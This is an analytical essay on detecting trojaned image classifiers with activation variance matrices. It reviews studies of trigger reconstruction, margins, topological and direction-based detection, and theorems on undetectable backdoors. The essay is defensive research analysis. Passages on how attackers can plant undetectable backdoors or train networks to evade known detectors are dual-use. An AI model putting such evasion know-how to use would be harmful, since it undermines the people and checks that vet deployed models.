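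The baseline doesn't apply at CONF because the softmax is curved. Suppose a two-class network's outputs before the softmax differ by 2, 3 and 4 at brightness factors 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The confidence is then 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98, so darkening the image changes it by 0.07 and brightening it by only 0.03, even though no unit has switched. Hein and colleagues prove that multiplying almost any input by ever larger factors pushes the confidence towards 1, though they note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, whose pixel values are limited. But the flattening in the example occurs at moderate factors, so we should expect some asymmetry at CONF even in a clean network.

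### Why size has no such baseline

Resizing does not move an image along a straight line through the input space. Suppose the centre of the image stays fixed. When the image shrinks to 0.7 times its size, a pixel 10 places from the centre shows what was originally 14.3 places away. When the image grows to 1.3 times its size, the same pixel shows what was originally 7.7 places away. Between these two sizes, the pixel shows the points in between, so its value can rise and fall several times. Even a network that stayed in one linear region throughout would therefore produce an irregular curve.

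Shrinking and enlarging aren't symmetric either. Increasing the size factor from 0.70 to 0.72 enlarges the content by 2.9%, while increasing it from 1.28 to 1.30 enlarges it by only 1.6%. If a network's summary were the natural logarithm of the size factor, it would respond equally to equal percentage changes, and its matrix entry would be 0.36 for factors 0.7 and 1.0 but only 0.26 for 1.0 and 1.3. Shrinking also destroys detail that becomes too fine for the pixel grid, a limit that enlarging doesn't have. According to the Nyquist sampling theorem, which Liao discusses in his thesis, a signal needs more than two samples for each cycle of its finest detail. A pattern that repeats every two pixels would have to repeat every 1.4 pixels after shrinking to 0.7, which the grid can't represent.

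*ML4ML* reports the statistics for one normally trained network under brightness changes and another under size changes. Both networks have the same 13-layer design and were trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Change | Position and summary | Gradient | Discontinuity | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | CONF, maximum | 2.05 | 2.25 | 0.24 |
| Brightness | CONV-1, maximum | 2.07 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
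| Brightness | CONV-2, mean | 2.08 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| Size | CONF, maximum | 0.72 | 1.75 | 0.19 |
| Size | CONV-1, maximum | 0.75 | 1.78 | 0.20 |
| Size | CONV-1, mean | 0.86 | 2.03 | 0.22 |

For 31 settings, exactly proportional growth gives a gradient of 5.12 by the printed formula. Brightness comes closer to this than size does, as expected, but is still far below it. Discontinuity and asymmetry don't show the same contrast between brightness and size. They are lowest for brightness at CONV-1, but at CONV-2 they are nearly as high for brightness as for size, even though the straight-line argument applies equally to both layers. With only one network for each kind of change, some of these differences may come from the networks themselves. A clean network can have discontinuity and asymmetry well above zero, so a defender would have to compare a suspect network with clean ones rather than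 with the theoretical baseline.

### Patterns in the matrix

Liao and colleagues also display the matrices as images, with colours from dark blue for small entries to yellow for large ones. Normally the colours change smoothly from the diagonal towards the top left and bottom right corners, where the settings are furthest apart. How quickly they change varies between networks and between positions in the same network. In one example, the entries under rotation grow slowly at CONF and rapidly at CONV-2.

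They call one irregular pattern a "sub-domain partition", in which blocks of the matrix look different because the network responds differently in different parts of the range. Their example is the brightness matrix whose darker and brighter halves don't match. This pattern raises both discontinuity and asymmetry, much as the jump does in the worked example.

Another pattern has bright dots at the middle of the four edges. The images at the two extremes then differ more from the original than from each other. This would happen if an activation peaked at normal brightness and fell on both sides, with values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The entry for the two extremes is zero, but the entry for either extreme and the original is 0.2. Asymmetry doesn't detect this pattern, because darkening and brightening have the same effect, but discontinuity does, since the entries for settings two places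 apart are 0.2, 0 and 0.2. The gradient is 0.08, compared with 1.82 for five settings with steady growth.

The example of dots comes from a rotation matrix at CONV-1. The same network's rotation matrix at CONF looks smooth, so a tester who examined only the outputs would have noticed nothing unusual.

An abrupt transition is a sudden change in colour from one cell to the next. If the network responds oddly to a single setting, every cell in that setting's row and column is affected, forming a cross. Liao and colleagues suggest that a strong transition in their example may come from one harmful transformation or from inputs that the network handles badly. The second explanation is better supported, because the example is from one of the networks whose jagged matrices became smooth once a few extreme images were removed.

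### The link to robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every transformation in a set. It is much easier to calculate than a variance matrix and requires no access to the network's internals. Liao and colleagues measured how closely three of their statistics follow robust accuracy and ordinary accuracy.

| Statistic | Robust accuracy, CONF | Robust accuracy, CONV-1 | Ordinary accuracy, CONF | Ordinary accuracy, CONV-1 |
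|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared mean | −0.63 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Discontinuity | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Gradient | −0.47 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.21 |

The largest correlation with robust accuracy at CONF, −0.63, accounts for only about 40% of the variation between networks, though Liao and colleagues call the correlations strong. They don't say which networks or which transformation the figures come from. The squared mean's negative correlation is unsurprising, because a network whose confidence changes a lot is also more likely to change its answer.

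The sign for the gradient is less intuitive, because a high gradient means smooth, steady growth but goes with lower robust accuracy. One possible reason is that a network that steadily loses confidence as the image changes has very regular steps, while small fluctuations make up most of each step in a network that barely responds. A low gradient is therefore not in itself a sign of a fault, although a sudden jump can also lower the gradient.

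At CONV-1, the squared mean has almost no relationship with robust accuracy, perhaps partly because the scale of the activations is arbitrary. The final layers can also cancel out or amplify changes in CONV-1. Discontinuity keeps more of its correlation, at −0.34, but this accounts for only about 12% of the variation in robust accuracy.

A weak correlation does not show whether the statistics at CONV-1 contain useful information or mostly noise. The matrices do differ in ways that robust accuracy does not capture. Liao and colleagues show twelve networks with robust accuracy between 64.3% and 68.0% under rotation, all with different matrices. In *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, Liao and Chen found the same when they replaced the backgrounds of photographs. Four of their networks had equal accuracy and equal worst-case accuracy but visibly different patterns.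 They compare this to Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different when plotted. Different matrices can also share the same values for all 16 statistics.

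## Why would a hidden trigger leave traces when no trigger is shown?

A variance matrix made from ordinary images can reveal a trojan only if planting the trojan also changes how the network responds to images without the trigger.

A hidden trigger could plausibly leave traces because the trojan and the classifier share one set of weights, so the units that detect the trigger also process every ordinary image. Several studies have found differences between trojaned and clean networks that are consistent with this explanation, though most did more than record activations on ordinary images.

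### Recovering a trigger from noise

A typical trigger works on almost any image, which suggests that the network contains a shortcut from the trigger to the target class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, looked for this shortcut without real images. Their detector starts from random noise and adjusts it over 5,000 steps to maximize the activations just before the fully connected layers. A penalty keeps the altered area small. In trojaned networks, the alteration often resembled the trigger, sometimes in a different colour or place, while in clean networks it looked like more noise. The detector flags a network if the alteration greatly increases the network's output for one class.

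In a test on 10 trojaned and 10 clean networks, the detector's ROC-AUC was 0.99. The trace was weaker when the trojan was less effective. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate was 82% and the ROC-AUC was 0.94. With 0.5% poisoned, they fell to 30% and 0.70.

The weights of these networks evidently contained enough information about the trigger to reconstruct it. But the reconstruction took a long search, starting from noise, for inputs that excite the trojan. The brightness test uses 31 fixed versions of an image and does not search for the trigger.

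### Margins and a shared direction

A classifier's margin is the size of the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's answer, averaged over many images. In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues measured margins on clean images for 3,460 networks, about half of them trojaned. The triggers included 47 patches and four colour filters. The researchers also measured the margins of networks from an early TrojAI collection.

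| Networks | Clean | Trojan with one target for all classes | Trojan with a different target for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | 5.73 | 3.44 | not included |
| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.846 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.974 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 |

Trojans with a single target reduced the margin in every collection, by 40% in TrojAI and 3% in CIFAR-10. Trojans with a different target for each class increased the margin in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Edraki and colleagues suggest that in this second case the triggered images act like difficult training examples, which push the boundaries between classes further away. If a smaller margin makes the confidence less stable under brightness changes, some trojans would raise the mean of the matrix at CONF and others would lower it.

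The shortest paths from clean images to a decision boundary also pointed in more similar directions in trojaned networks than in clean ones. Edraki and colleagues built a detector that estimates this shared direction from a sample of images, then pushes the remaining images along it. If at least half of them change class, the detector reports a trojan. On CIFAR-10, it classified 98.7% of the networks correctly when it pushed the images a distance of 10, but only 63.8% at a distance of 5 and 60.7% at 15. Too few images changed class at the shorter distance, even in trojaned networks, and too many changed at the longer one, even in clean networks.

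Brightness changes move each image along its own line, towards or away from black, rather than along this shared direction. They are also large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, dimming a typical CIFAR-10 photograph to 70% of its original brightness moves it by roughly 9 units, about ten times the average margin. Even so, the confidence of the normal network that Liao and colleagues tested typically changed by only about four percentage points. A boundary can be very close in one direction without affecting the response to brightness.

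### Stronger correlations between layers

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing the assumption directly in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021). They trained 70 clean and 70 trojaned 18-layer networks (ResNet18) on MNIST. For each network, they calculated the correlation ρ between the activations of pairs of units across many images and used 1 − ρ as the distance between the units.

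They then gradually raised a distance threshold, linking units whose distance fell below it. As the threshold rose, separate groups of units merged, and loops of linked units appeared and later filled in. In the trojaned networks, groups merged at smaller distances, which means the correlations were stronger, and the most persistent loops lasted over a wider range of thresholds. Both differences were statistically significant at the 99% level. The loops often included a link between an early layer and a late one, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a shortcut from units that detect the trigger to units that determine the network's answer.

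The first version of this experiment included images with the trigger. Zheng and colleagues then repeated it using clean images with single pixels set to random values, and still found significant differences. Like a variance matrix, this second version required no triggered images and no search for the trigger. However, randomized pixels are small, local changes, so they resemble a patch trigger more than a brightness change does. Only about 10 of the 70 trojaned networks had markedly long shortcuts, so the average difference between the groups does not mean that every trojan left this trace.

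Detection also depends on how the activations are summarised. On ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a detector using the topological features had a ROC-AUC of 0.97, while one using simpler statistics of the same correlations reached 0.81. A variance matrix keeps only one number per layer and image, so it discards much more information.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a detector from Wang and colleagues' paper, which scored 0.52 on the same CIFAR-10 networks and 0.45 and 0.51 on two groups of TrojAI networks, all close to chance. The CIFAR-10 trojans worked only on images from one source class, so the shortcut may have been harder to find from arbitrary starting images. That can't explain the TrojAI results, because those trojans worked on every class. The near-perfect result from noise images therefore doesn't carry over to trojaned networks in general.

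### One direction that switches the trojan on and off

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied how a network represents a trigger internally. Vision transformers divide an image into square pieces and exchange information between them, instead of using convolutional filters. The researchers ran the same images with and without the trigger, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences to get a single direction in the space of activations.

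They tested it on 33 networks with highly effective trojans. Adding the direction to the activations of clean images sent 93.7% of them to the target class on average. Subtracting it from the activations of triggered images restored the correct answer for 53.8%. Removing the direction from the weights reduced the attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images only fell from 82.8% to 82.0%.

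These interventions show that the direction controls the trojan, at least in vision transformers. The trojan could leave a trace on clean images if their activations had a small component along this direction that varied with brightness. But removing the direction lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the networks hardly needed it to classify clean images. This suggests that the trojan is mostly inactive when the trigger is absent.

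Finding the direction requires the trigger, which a defender doesn't have. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of trojans in the weights alone. This worked well for two subtle triggers that change the whole image, one by warping it slightly and the other by reducing its number of colour levels, but it failed for patches.

### Which triggers might respond to brightness?

None of these experiments varied brightness or size systematically, so predictions about variance matrices are hypotheses. The most promising case is a filter trigger that changes colours in a similar way to a brightness change.

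Suppose the trigger is a filter that gives images a warm tint, and the network has a ReLU unit that computes the average red value minus the average blue value, minus 60. In a slightly warm photograph without the filter, red might exceed blue by 50, so the unit is off. Brightening the photograph multiplies this difference by the same factor as the pixel values, so the unit switches on once the factor passes 1.2. If this happened in many photographs at similar brightness levels, the response would bend partway through the range, and both discontinuity and asymmetry would rise.

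The effect would not occur in every image. In a grey photograph, red and blue are equal at every brightness level, so the unit never switches on. Training also makes the network less likely to treat naturally warm photographs as triggered, since this would cause errors on clean images. But a trigger unit can be weakly active without changing the predicted class, and this activity might show up in the convolutional matrices even when it does not show up in CONF.

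Other filters are much less like a brightness change. The negative filter for greyscale images turns a pixel value of 200 into 55 and 55 into 200. A brightness change moves both values in the same direction, so there is no particular reason for it to activate units that detect the negative.

Brightness changes may have no effect on a unit that detects the trigger patch. Hossain and Oates's trigger was a white square in the lower right corner of MNIST images, where the pixels are normally black. Multiplying a black pixel's value of zero by any factor still gives zero, so a unit whose input comes only from this corner receives the same input at all 31 settings. In colour photographs, brightening could have a slight effect by turning light areas pure white, which might make them look like a white patch. However, clean networks receive the same altered images, so a tester would have to show that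 trojaned networks react to them more strongly.

### Could resizing imitate a patch?

Resizing rearranges local detail, so it's more likely than a brightness change to create something that looks like a patch. MNIST digits usually fit in a central area of 20×20 pixels, which leaves a border of about four pixels. If a tester enlarges a digit by a factor of 1.3, the corner where Hossain and Oates placed their trigger shows the part of the image that was 7.7 to 10.8 pixels from the centre, both horizontally and vertically. Part of a stroke can then appear there and activate the trigger units.

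When a photograph is scaled, a window or a sign in it might briefly match the size of the trigger. This would probably happen at a different scale in each image, and in some it would never happen. Averaging over many images would spread the effect across the matrix, which might raise the mean slightly without producing a clear jump. Discontinuity and asymmetry would change more if many images matched the trigger at the same scale. Shrinking the images might cause this if the software always fills the space around them with the same border.

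Resizing is unlikely to reveal a filter trigger, because it leaves most colours almost unchanged. If these hypotheses are correct, brightness matrices would be more useful for detecting filters and size matrices for detecting patches. A test on trojaned networks would have to report the two trigger types separately, since the average result could be good even if detection failed completely on one of them.

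### How a trojan can stay silent

Suppose a ReLU unit that detects the trigger averages the 16 pixels in a corner and subtracts 200. A white patch, with a value of 255, activates the unit. If the corner's average in a clean image is below about 153, the unit stays at zero even when the tester brightens the image by a factor of 1.3. If this is true of every test image, the unit contributes nothing to any entry of the matrix, however strongly the real trigger activates it.

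Even when trigger units respond, averaging over the layer can hide their response. Suppose a layer has 2,048 units and a mean activation of 0.5 that grows in proportion to brightness. The mean then rises by 0.3 as the brightness factor goes from 0.7 to 1.3. If 20 trigger units also go from 0 to 1 over this range, they add less than 0.01 to that rise, or about 3%. Differences between clean networks could easily be larger. Using the maximum activation instead of the mean avoids this dilution, but a trigger unit affects the maximum only if it becomes the most active unit in the layer. This is likely when the trigger is present, but much less likely on clean images.

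### What the undetectability theorems cover

A trojan could also be designed to leave no detectable traces. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a limit on what any detector can achieve. They compare an honest training procedure with one that plants a backdoor, and call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at which procedure produced a given network. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Their two main results differ in how much access the tester has to the network.

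The first result applies to any classifier but assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues add a mechanism that checks whether an input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The mechanism overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

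Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. Dimming or resizing ordinary photographs is extraordinarily unlikely to produce a valid signature, so every matrix at CONF would be the same as for the original classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that a tester with access to the weights might still notice the signature checker. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to image classification and reports that checking signatures adds considerable computation.

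The second result is stronger because the tester sees all the weights and the training data. But it covers only two special kinds of network with a single hidden layer, one using cosine functions and the other using ReLU. Both have random weights in the hidden layer, and the attacker replaces these with weights that look equally random but contain a secret pattern. The proof for the cosine networks assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are grids of points, are hard to solve. The proof for the ReLU networks assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data.

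No efficient detector can work on these networks, including one that uses variance matrices, because a tester computes those from the weights and a set of images. But neither network has convolutional layers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such undetectable backdoors are possible in general models.

Later research has partly closed this gap. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a wider range of networks through program obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code while preserving its behaviour. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider this approach far from practical. Their proof covers certain deep networks and holds even against testers with unlimited computing power, up to a small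 error. However, their backdoor gives very different inputs nearly the same output, which differs from sending triggered images to a chosen class.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends guarantees of undetectability to ordinary pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional ones. The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, so the convolutional activations and the variance matrices at CONV-1 and CONV-2 stay the same. Only the matrices at CONF could reveal the backdoor. The proof compares the backdoored network with a clean one that has random noise added to its weights, so the backdoored network might still be distinguishable from a normally trained one. In the experiments, the attack also reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

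### Why ordinary poisoning is easier to detect

Goldwasser and colleagues prove only that some carefully constructed backdoors are undetectable. An attacker who only poisons the training data does not choose the weights. Training settles on any weights that fit the mix of clean and poisoned data, and it does not favor weights that make the network internally resemble a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning "likely fail to be undetectable".

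One argument for such traces comes from methods that find poisoned training images by looking for unusual patterns in the network's activations. Those methods examine images that contain the trigger, so their success doesn't show that clean images would reveal anything. Zheng and colleagues' experiment with altered pixels is better evidence for traces on clean images, and they also created their trojans by poisoning the training data.

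An attacker who controls the whole training process can train the network to evade a known detector. Karayalçin and colleagues say that such an attacker could evade their weight-based method fairly easily. Variance matrices are probably no safer, because the attacker can compute them during training and adjust the network until they look normal.

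## Do these statistics separate anomalous models from normal ones?

Liao and colleagues trained 600 networks, some with deliberate faults, and tested whether an assessor could use the statistics to identify those that responded badly to changes in brightness, size or rotation. Their best assessor agreed with human experts on 88% to 95% of the networks. But the experts judged whether a network was invariant, not whether it had a fault, and none of the listed faults was a trojan.

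### The networks and their faults

Of the 600 networks, 450 had a 13-layer design called VGG13bn and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The other 150 had five layers, three convolutional and two fully connected, and classified MNIST digits. The number of epochs, or passes through the training images, ranged from 1 to 2,000. The batch size, the number of images the network processes before each weight update, ranged from 4 to 16,384.

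The networks also differed in augmentation, which means adding rotated, resized, dimmed or brightened copies of the training images so that they learn to ignore such changes.

Some networks had one of these faults:

- noisy data: random noise with random labels in the training set
- data leakage: training on part of the test set
- wrong labels: random errors in the labels of some training images
- other faults, such as a smaller training set, unshuffled images or a gap in the augmentation, for example no rotations between 0° and 5°

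Of these, wrong labels are the most similar to a trojan, because poisoning also mislabels training images. But random label errors on ordinary images interfere with the main task, so they may well change the activation statistics on ordinary images more than a trojan does.

None of these faults is a trojan, so any of the 600 networks that a trojan detector flagged would be a false positive.

### How the experts labelled the networks

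Three professionals, each with at least seven years of experience, labelled every network "invariant" or "variant", and the majority decided. They saw the training settings, the curves showing how the error fell during training, and the variance matrices. Under the general guideline, a network was invariant if it met four conditions:

1. Its augmentation covered the whole tested range, such as brightness factors from 0.7 to 1.3.
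2. The training curves showed no obvious underfitting (learning too little) or overfitting (memorising the training images).
3. Its matrices looked normal, with no large values, crosses or jagged patterns.
4. Nothing had gone wrong in training that cast doubt on its invariance.

The experts mostly agreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.793. If the two labels were equally common, two experts would agree on about 90% of the networks. Liao and colleagues call the majority vote a "pseudo ground truth" because no standard definition exists of how invariant a network has to be.

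### How well the assessors reproduced the labels

The main experiment used four groups of 150 networks, one for each combination of task and transformation. The labels in each group were fairly balanced. In the brightness group, 78 networks were invariant and 72 variant. In the size group, 56 were invariant and 94 variant, so an assessor that labelled every network "variant" would have been 63% accurate.

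For each network, the assessor took 80 numbers as input, 16 statistics from each of the network's five matrices. The researchers trained it on 100 networks and tested it on the other 50, rotating the groups until they had tested it on all 150. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

They compared several kinds of assessor. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the discontinuity at CONV-2 is above a certain value. A random forest builds many trees from random samples of the networks and combines their answers. AdaBoost builds trees one after another, and each new tree gives more weight to the networks that earlier trees got wrong. The simplest comparison was a single threshold on robust accuracy. Liao's thesis repeats the results and adds logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the statistics into a probability.

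| Assessor | Brightness, CIFAR-10 | Size, CIFAR-10 | Rotation, CIFAR-10 | Rotation, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 91.4% | 94.7% | 91.3% | 87.7% |
| AdaBoost | 89.9% | 93.9% | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Decision tree | 84.0% | 91.3% | 84.7% | 82.9% |
| Logistic regression | 80.7% | 80.0% | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| Linear regression | 72.7% | 78.8% | 75.5% | 68.3% |
| Robust accuracy | 79.3% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

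The random forest matched the experts on about 137 of the 150 networks for brightness, compared with 119 for robust accuracy, and on 142 for size, compared with 118. Liao and colleagues suggest that the forest beat AdaBoost because some labels are wrong and AdaBoost gives extra weight to the networks that don't fit the pattern. Linear regression probably did badly because it had to estimate 80 weights from only 100 networks.

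The advantage over robust accuracy was much smaller on MNIST, at about four percentage points, and a single decision tree did slightly worse than robust accuracy. Liao and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to the network design, the digits or the way they trained the assessors. The MNIST gap may also be partly luck, because with 150 networks, sampling error can move a score of around 90% by four or five points in either direction. The gaps of 12 points for brightness and 16 for size are too large to be explained by sampling error.

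All these figures are overall accuracies, so they don't show how often the forest classified an invariant network as "variant". A defender needs that rate to estimate false alarms. If both kinds of error were equally common, it would be about 9% for brightness.

### Different images and more networks

The same test images produced the matrices for every network, so an assessor could have learned quirks of those images. To check this, Liao and colleagues used half the images for the networks the assessor learned from and the other half for the networks it judged. The forest still scored 90.7% for brightness and 94.2% for size. When the matrices came from randomly chosen proportions of the images, it scored 90.5% and 94.1%. The assessors were therefore not relying on one particular set of images.

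Another test covered all 450 CIFAR-10 networks at once. The scores were higher, but so was the score of robust accuracy.

| Assessor | Brightness | Size | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 97.3% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Robust accuracy | 93.1% | 92.8% | 92.2% |

These high scores were easier to reach because most of the 450 networks were variant. Many failed the first condition because they had been trained with augmentation for a different transformation, such as rotation instead of brightness. If only the 78 networks in the brightness group were invariant to brightness, an assessor could score 83% by calling every network variant. The forest still made far fewer errors than robust accuracy, about 12 instead of 31 for brightness.

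### Twelve networks with similar robust accuracy

The twelve networks with nearly equal robust accuracy under rotations of up to 15° in either direction show more clearly what affects one of the statistics. Liao and colleagues published the networks' training settings, labels and some of their statistics. The table sorts the networks by discontinuity at CONV-2, calculated from the maximum activation.

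| Network | Rotations in training | Recorded fault | Experts' label | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | ±90° | none | invariant | 0.758 |
| 2 | ±45° | none | invariant | 0.810 |
| 8 | ±20° | none | invariant | 0.878 |
| 13 | ±15° | none | invariant | 0.929 |
| 1 | ±15° | extreme activations | variant | 0.936 |
| 35 | ±15° | smaller training set | invariant | 0.944 |
| 17 | ±10° | none | variant | 1.345 |
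| 12 | ±15° | none (only 3 epochs) | variant | 1.401 |
| 61 | ±5° | data leakage | variant | 1.456 |
| 264 | none (size changes only) | data leakage | variant | 1.530 |
| 85 | ±5° | noisy data | variant | 2.059 |
| 73 | ±5° | wrong labels | variant | 2.416 |

Discontinuity separates the labels almost perfectly. It is below 0.95 for all five invariant networks and above 1.3 for six of the seven variant ones. Robust accuracy could not have separated them, because the networks were chosen to have nearly equal robust accuracy. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading, because the five networks with planted faults averaged 90.2%, higher than the 88.2% average for the six with no recorded fault.

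But discontinuity correlates more closely with the range of training rotations than with the faults. It rises steadily as the range narrows from ±90° to ±10°, and every network trained on ±5° or on no rotations has a discontinuity above 1.4. The only clear exception is network 12, which trained for just three epochs. A narrow range probably raises discontinuity because a network trained on rotations of up to 5° handles those evenly but responds more strongly to larger ones.

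A threshold of 1.3 flags four of the five networks with planted faults, but also two of the six with no recorded fault. Those four all had too little rotation in training, so they might have exceeded the threshold even without a planted fault. The one it misses, network 35, is the only network with a planted fault whose training covered the full range of rotations. The experts also labelled it invariant.

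Wrong labels and noisy data may have contributed to the two highest discontinuity values, those of networks 73 and 85. Both are clearly higher than the value for network 61, which also trained on ±5° but had leaked data instead. However, no fault-free network trained on ±5° is available for comparison, and network 61 was also trained on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes.

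Network 1 shows why an assessor needs more than one statistic. Its extreme activations barely affected discontinuity at CONV-2, but its asymmetry at CONV-1, calculated from the mean activation, was 0.047, compared with 0.009 or less for the invariant networks. A rule that flags a network if its discontinuity is above 1.3 or its asymmetry is above 0.04 would match all twelve labels. But such a rule is easy to find after seeing the labels, and this one would still flag two fault-free networks and miss network 35.

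The squared mean at CONF did not separate the invariant networks from the variant ones. Its values in the invariant networks ranged from 0.010 to 0.014, which falls within the variant networks' range of 0.007 to 0.016. Network 17, which the experts labelled variant, had the lowest value.

High discontinuity can therefore show that a network responds unevenly, but not why. A fault that leaves the response even will not raise discontinuity. The threshold of 1.3 can't be reused elsewhere, because another network, trained without any fault, had a discontinuity of 1.71 at CONV-1 under rotation, and the normal networks tested under brightness and size changes exceeded 1.3 at most positions. A defender would need a separate threshold for each transformation, position and summary. All twelve networks were tested under rotation, so they don't show whether discontinuity separates the labels equally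 well for brightness or size.

### Are the labels independent of the matrices?

The third labelling condition is that the matrices look normal, and the assessor's statistics come from those same matrices. Its score therefore partly measures how well it reproduces the experts' visual judgments. If the experts label a network variant anomalous because its matrix is jagged, detecting the jaggedness raises the assessor's score, whether or not the network has a real problem. The comparison with robust accuracy is also somewhat unfair, since the labels depend partly on the matrices, which only the assessor uses.

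The first condition is less circular. The experts knew how much augmentation each network had received, but the assessor did not have this information, so it could reproduce that part of the labels only if augmentation left traces in the matrices. The results for the twelve networks suggest that augmentation does leave such traces, but too little augmentation is not a sign of tampering.

A more independent test would use the planted faults as labels and compare faulty and fault-free networks with the same augmentation. Liao and colleagues recorded the faults and settings of all 600 networks, but their published scores use only the invariance labels. An experiment with trojans could avoid the circularity because the researchers would know which networks they had trojaned and would not need experts to look at the matrices.

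A later experiment removed part of the problem by hiding the training settings from the experts. Liao and Cheung (2022), in *Automated Invariance Testing for Machine Learning Models Using Sparse Linear Layers*, built a different kind of matrix. For each transformation, they trained a separate simple classifier on the features each network extracted from the images, with a penalty that set most of the classifier's weights to zero. Each matrix entry measured how much the weights differed between two of these classifiers. The matrices therefore show whether the same features remain useful when the images change, rather than how much the activations change.

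Liao reports in his thesis how consistently two professionals judged the 600 networks with this method. When they looked at only a few random examples, their kappa was 0.195, not much better than chance. It rose to 0.683 with the new matrices and the classifiers' weights, and to 0.708 when they also saw a score for how closely a classifier trained on all the transformations together resembled a combination of the separate ones.

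So experts can judge visual patterns fairly consistently without knowing how a network was trained. But both experts could still be wrong if they misread the same pattern in the same way. They also agreed somewhat less than the experts in the original study, where the kappas for pairs of experts ranged from 0.763 to 0.818. Knowing the training settings may have made those earlier judgements easier, but the two studies also used different experts and matrices.

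### Why a clean network might look anomalous

Ordinary training with little augmentation would probably be the most common cause of false alarms. Someone who downloads a classifier has no reason to expect that its developer trained it on brightness and size factors from 0.7 to 1.3. Under the labelling guideline, a network without this training is variant even if nothing went wrong. Liao and Chen's later study of changed backgrounds gives an idea of how often this might happen. Most of its 250 networks had no special training to cope with new backgrounds, and the experts labelled 62 of the 250 invariant, 118 variant and 70 borderline.

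Stopping training early may have a similar effect. Network 12 trained on the full range of rotations, but three epochs may not have been enough for it to learn an even response. Network 17 is harder to explain. It trained for 2,000 epochs, but with 16,384 images in each batch and only on rotations of up to 10°, so either the large batches or the narrow range could be responsible.

Extreme activations are linked to very small batches but don't always appear with them. Five of the twelve networks were trained on eight images at a time, and only network 1 had extreme activations. Network 13, which the experts labelled invariant, has the same listed settings as network 1, so the same settings can apparently produce a normal matrix in one training run and a jagged one in another. A defender who trains only one clean network for comparison could therefore be misled and would do better to train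 several.

Aliasing in the pooling layers could also cause irregularities. It should matter more for size changes than for brightness changes, because size changes move edges. Networks of the same design share the same pooling layers, so aliasing should affect them similarly. But when a defender compares networks with different designs, a difference in pooling could look like a fault.

A defender with the training records could easily rule out some of these causes. But the seller of a trojaned network could lie about its training, and many honest developers publish few details. Without reliable records, the defender can't tell from an uneven matrix alone whether the developer used little augmentation, stopped training early or planted a trojan.

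### Do the assessors work on other designs?

In the main experiment, each assessor learned from networks with the same design and training images as those it classified. Liao and colleagues had rotation matrices for both the CIFAR-10 and the MNIST networks, but do not report training an assessor on one group and testing it on the other. The assessor would probably have performed poorly in such a test, because the scale of the activations differs between designs.

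The background study included four variants of VGG, a ResNet18, and a vision transformer. Liao and Chen trained a random forest on two thirds of the 250 networks and tested it on the rest. Its labels matched the experts' 79.7% of the time, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points across ten random splits. Worst-case accuracy, the background study's equivalent of robust accuracy, was 64.4%, according to Liao. The forest scored lower than in the earlier experiment partly because there were three possible labels instead of two.

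These results show that an assessor can work on a mixture of designs. They don't show that it can judge a design it has never seen, because the random splits would normally put networks of each design in both the training and test groups. The experts again based their labels on the matrices, so the circularity remains.

Liao also used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs, to find which statistics one of these forests relied on most. These were the mean at the network's output and the share of large entries there. Both measure how much the output changes overall, which is close to what robust accuracy measures. This forest therefore relied less on irregular patterns or on the inner layers, where a trojan that leaves ordinary answers unchanged would be more likely to show up.

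Even when experts notice an irregular pattern, they may not know its cause. Liao and Chen suggest that an abrupt block in one network's matrix might indicate data leakage, and they recommend further examination before anyone uses the network.

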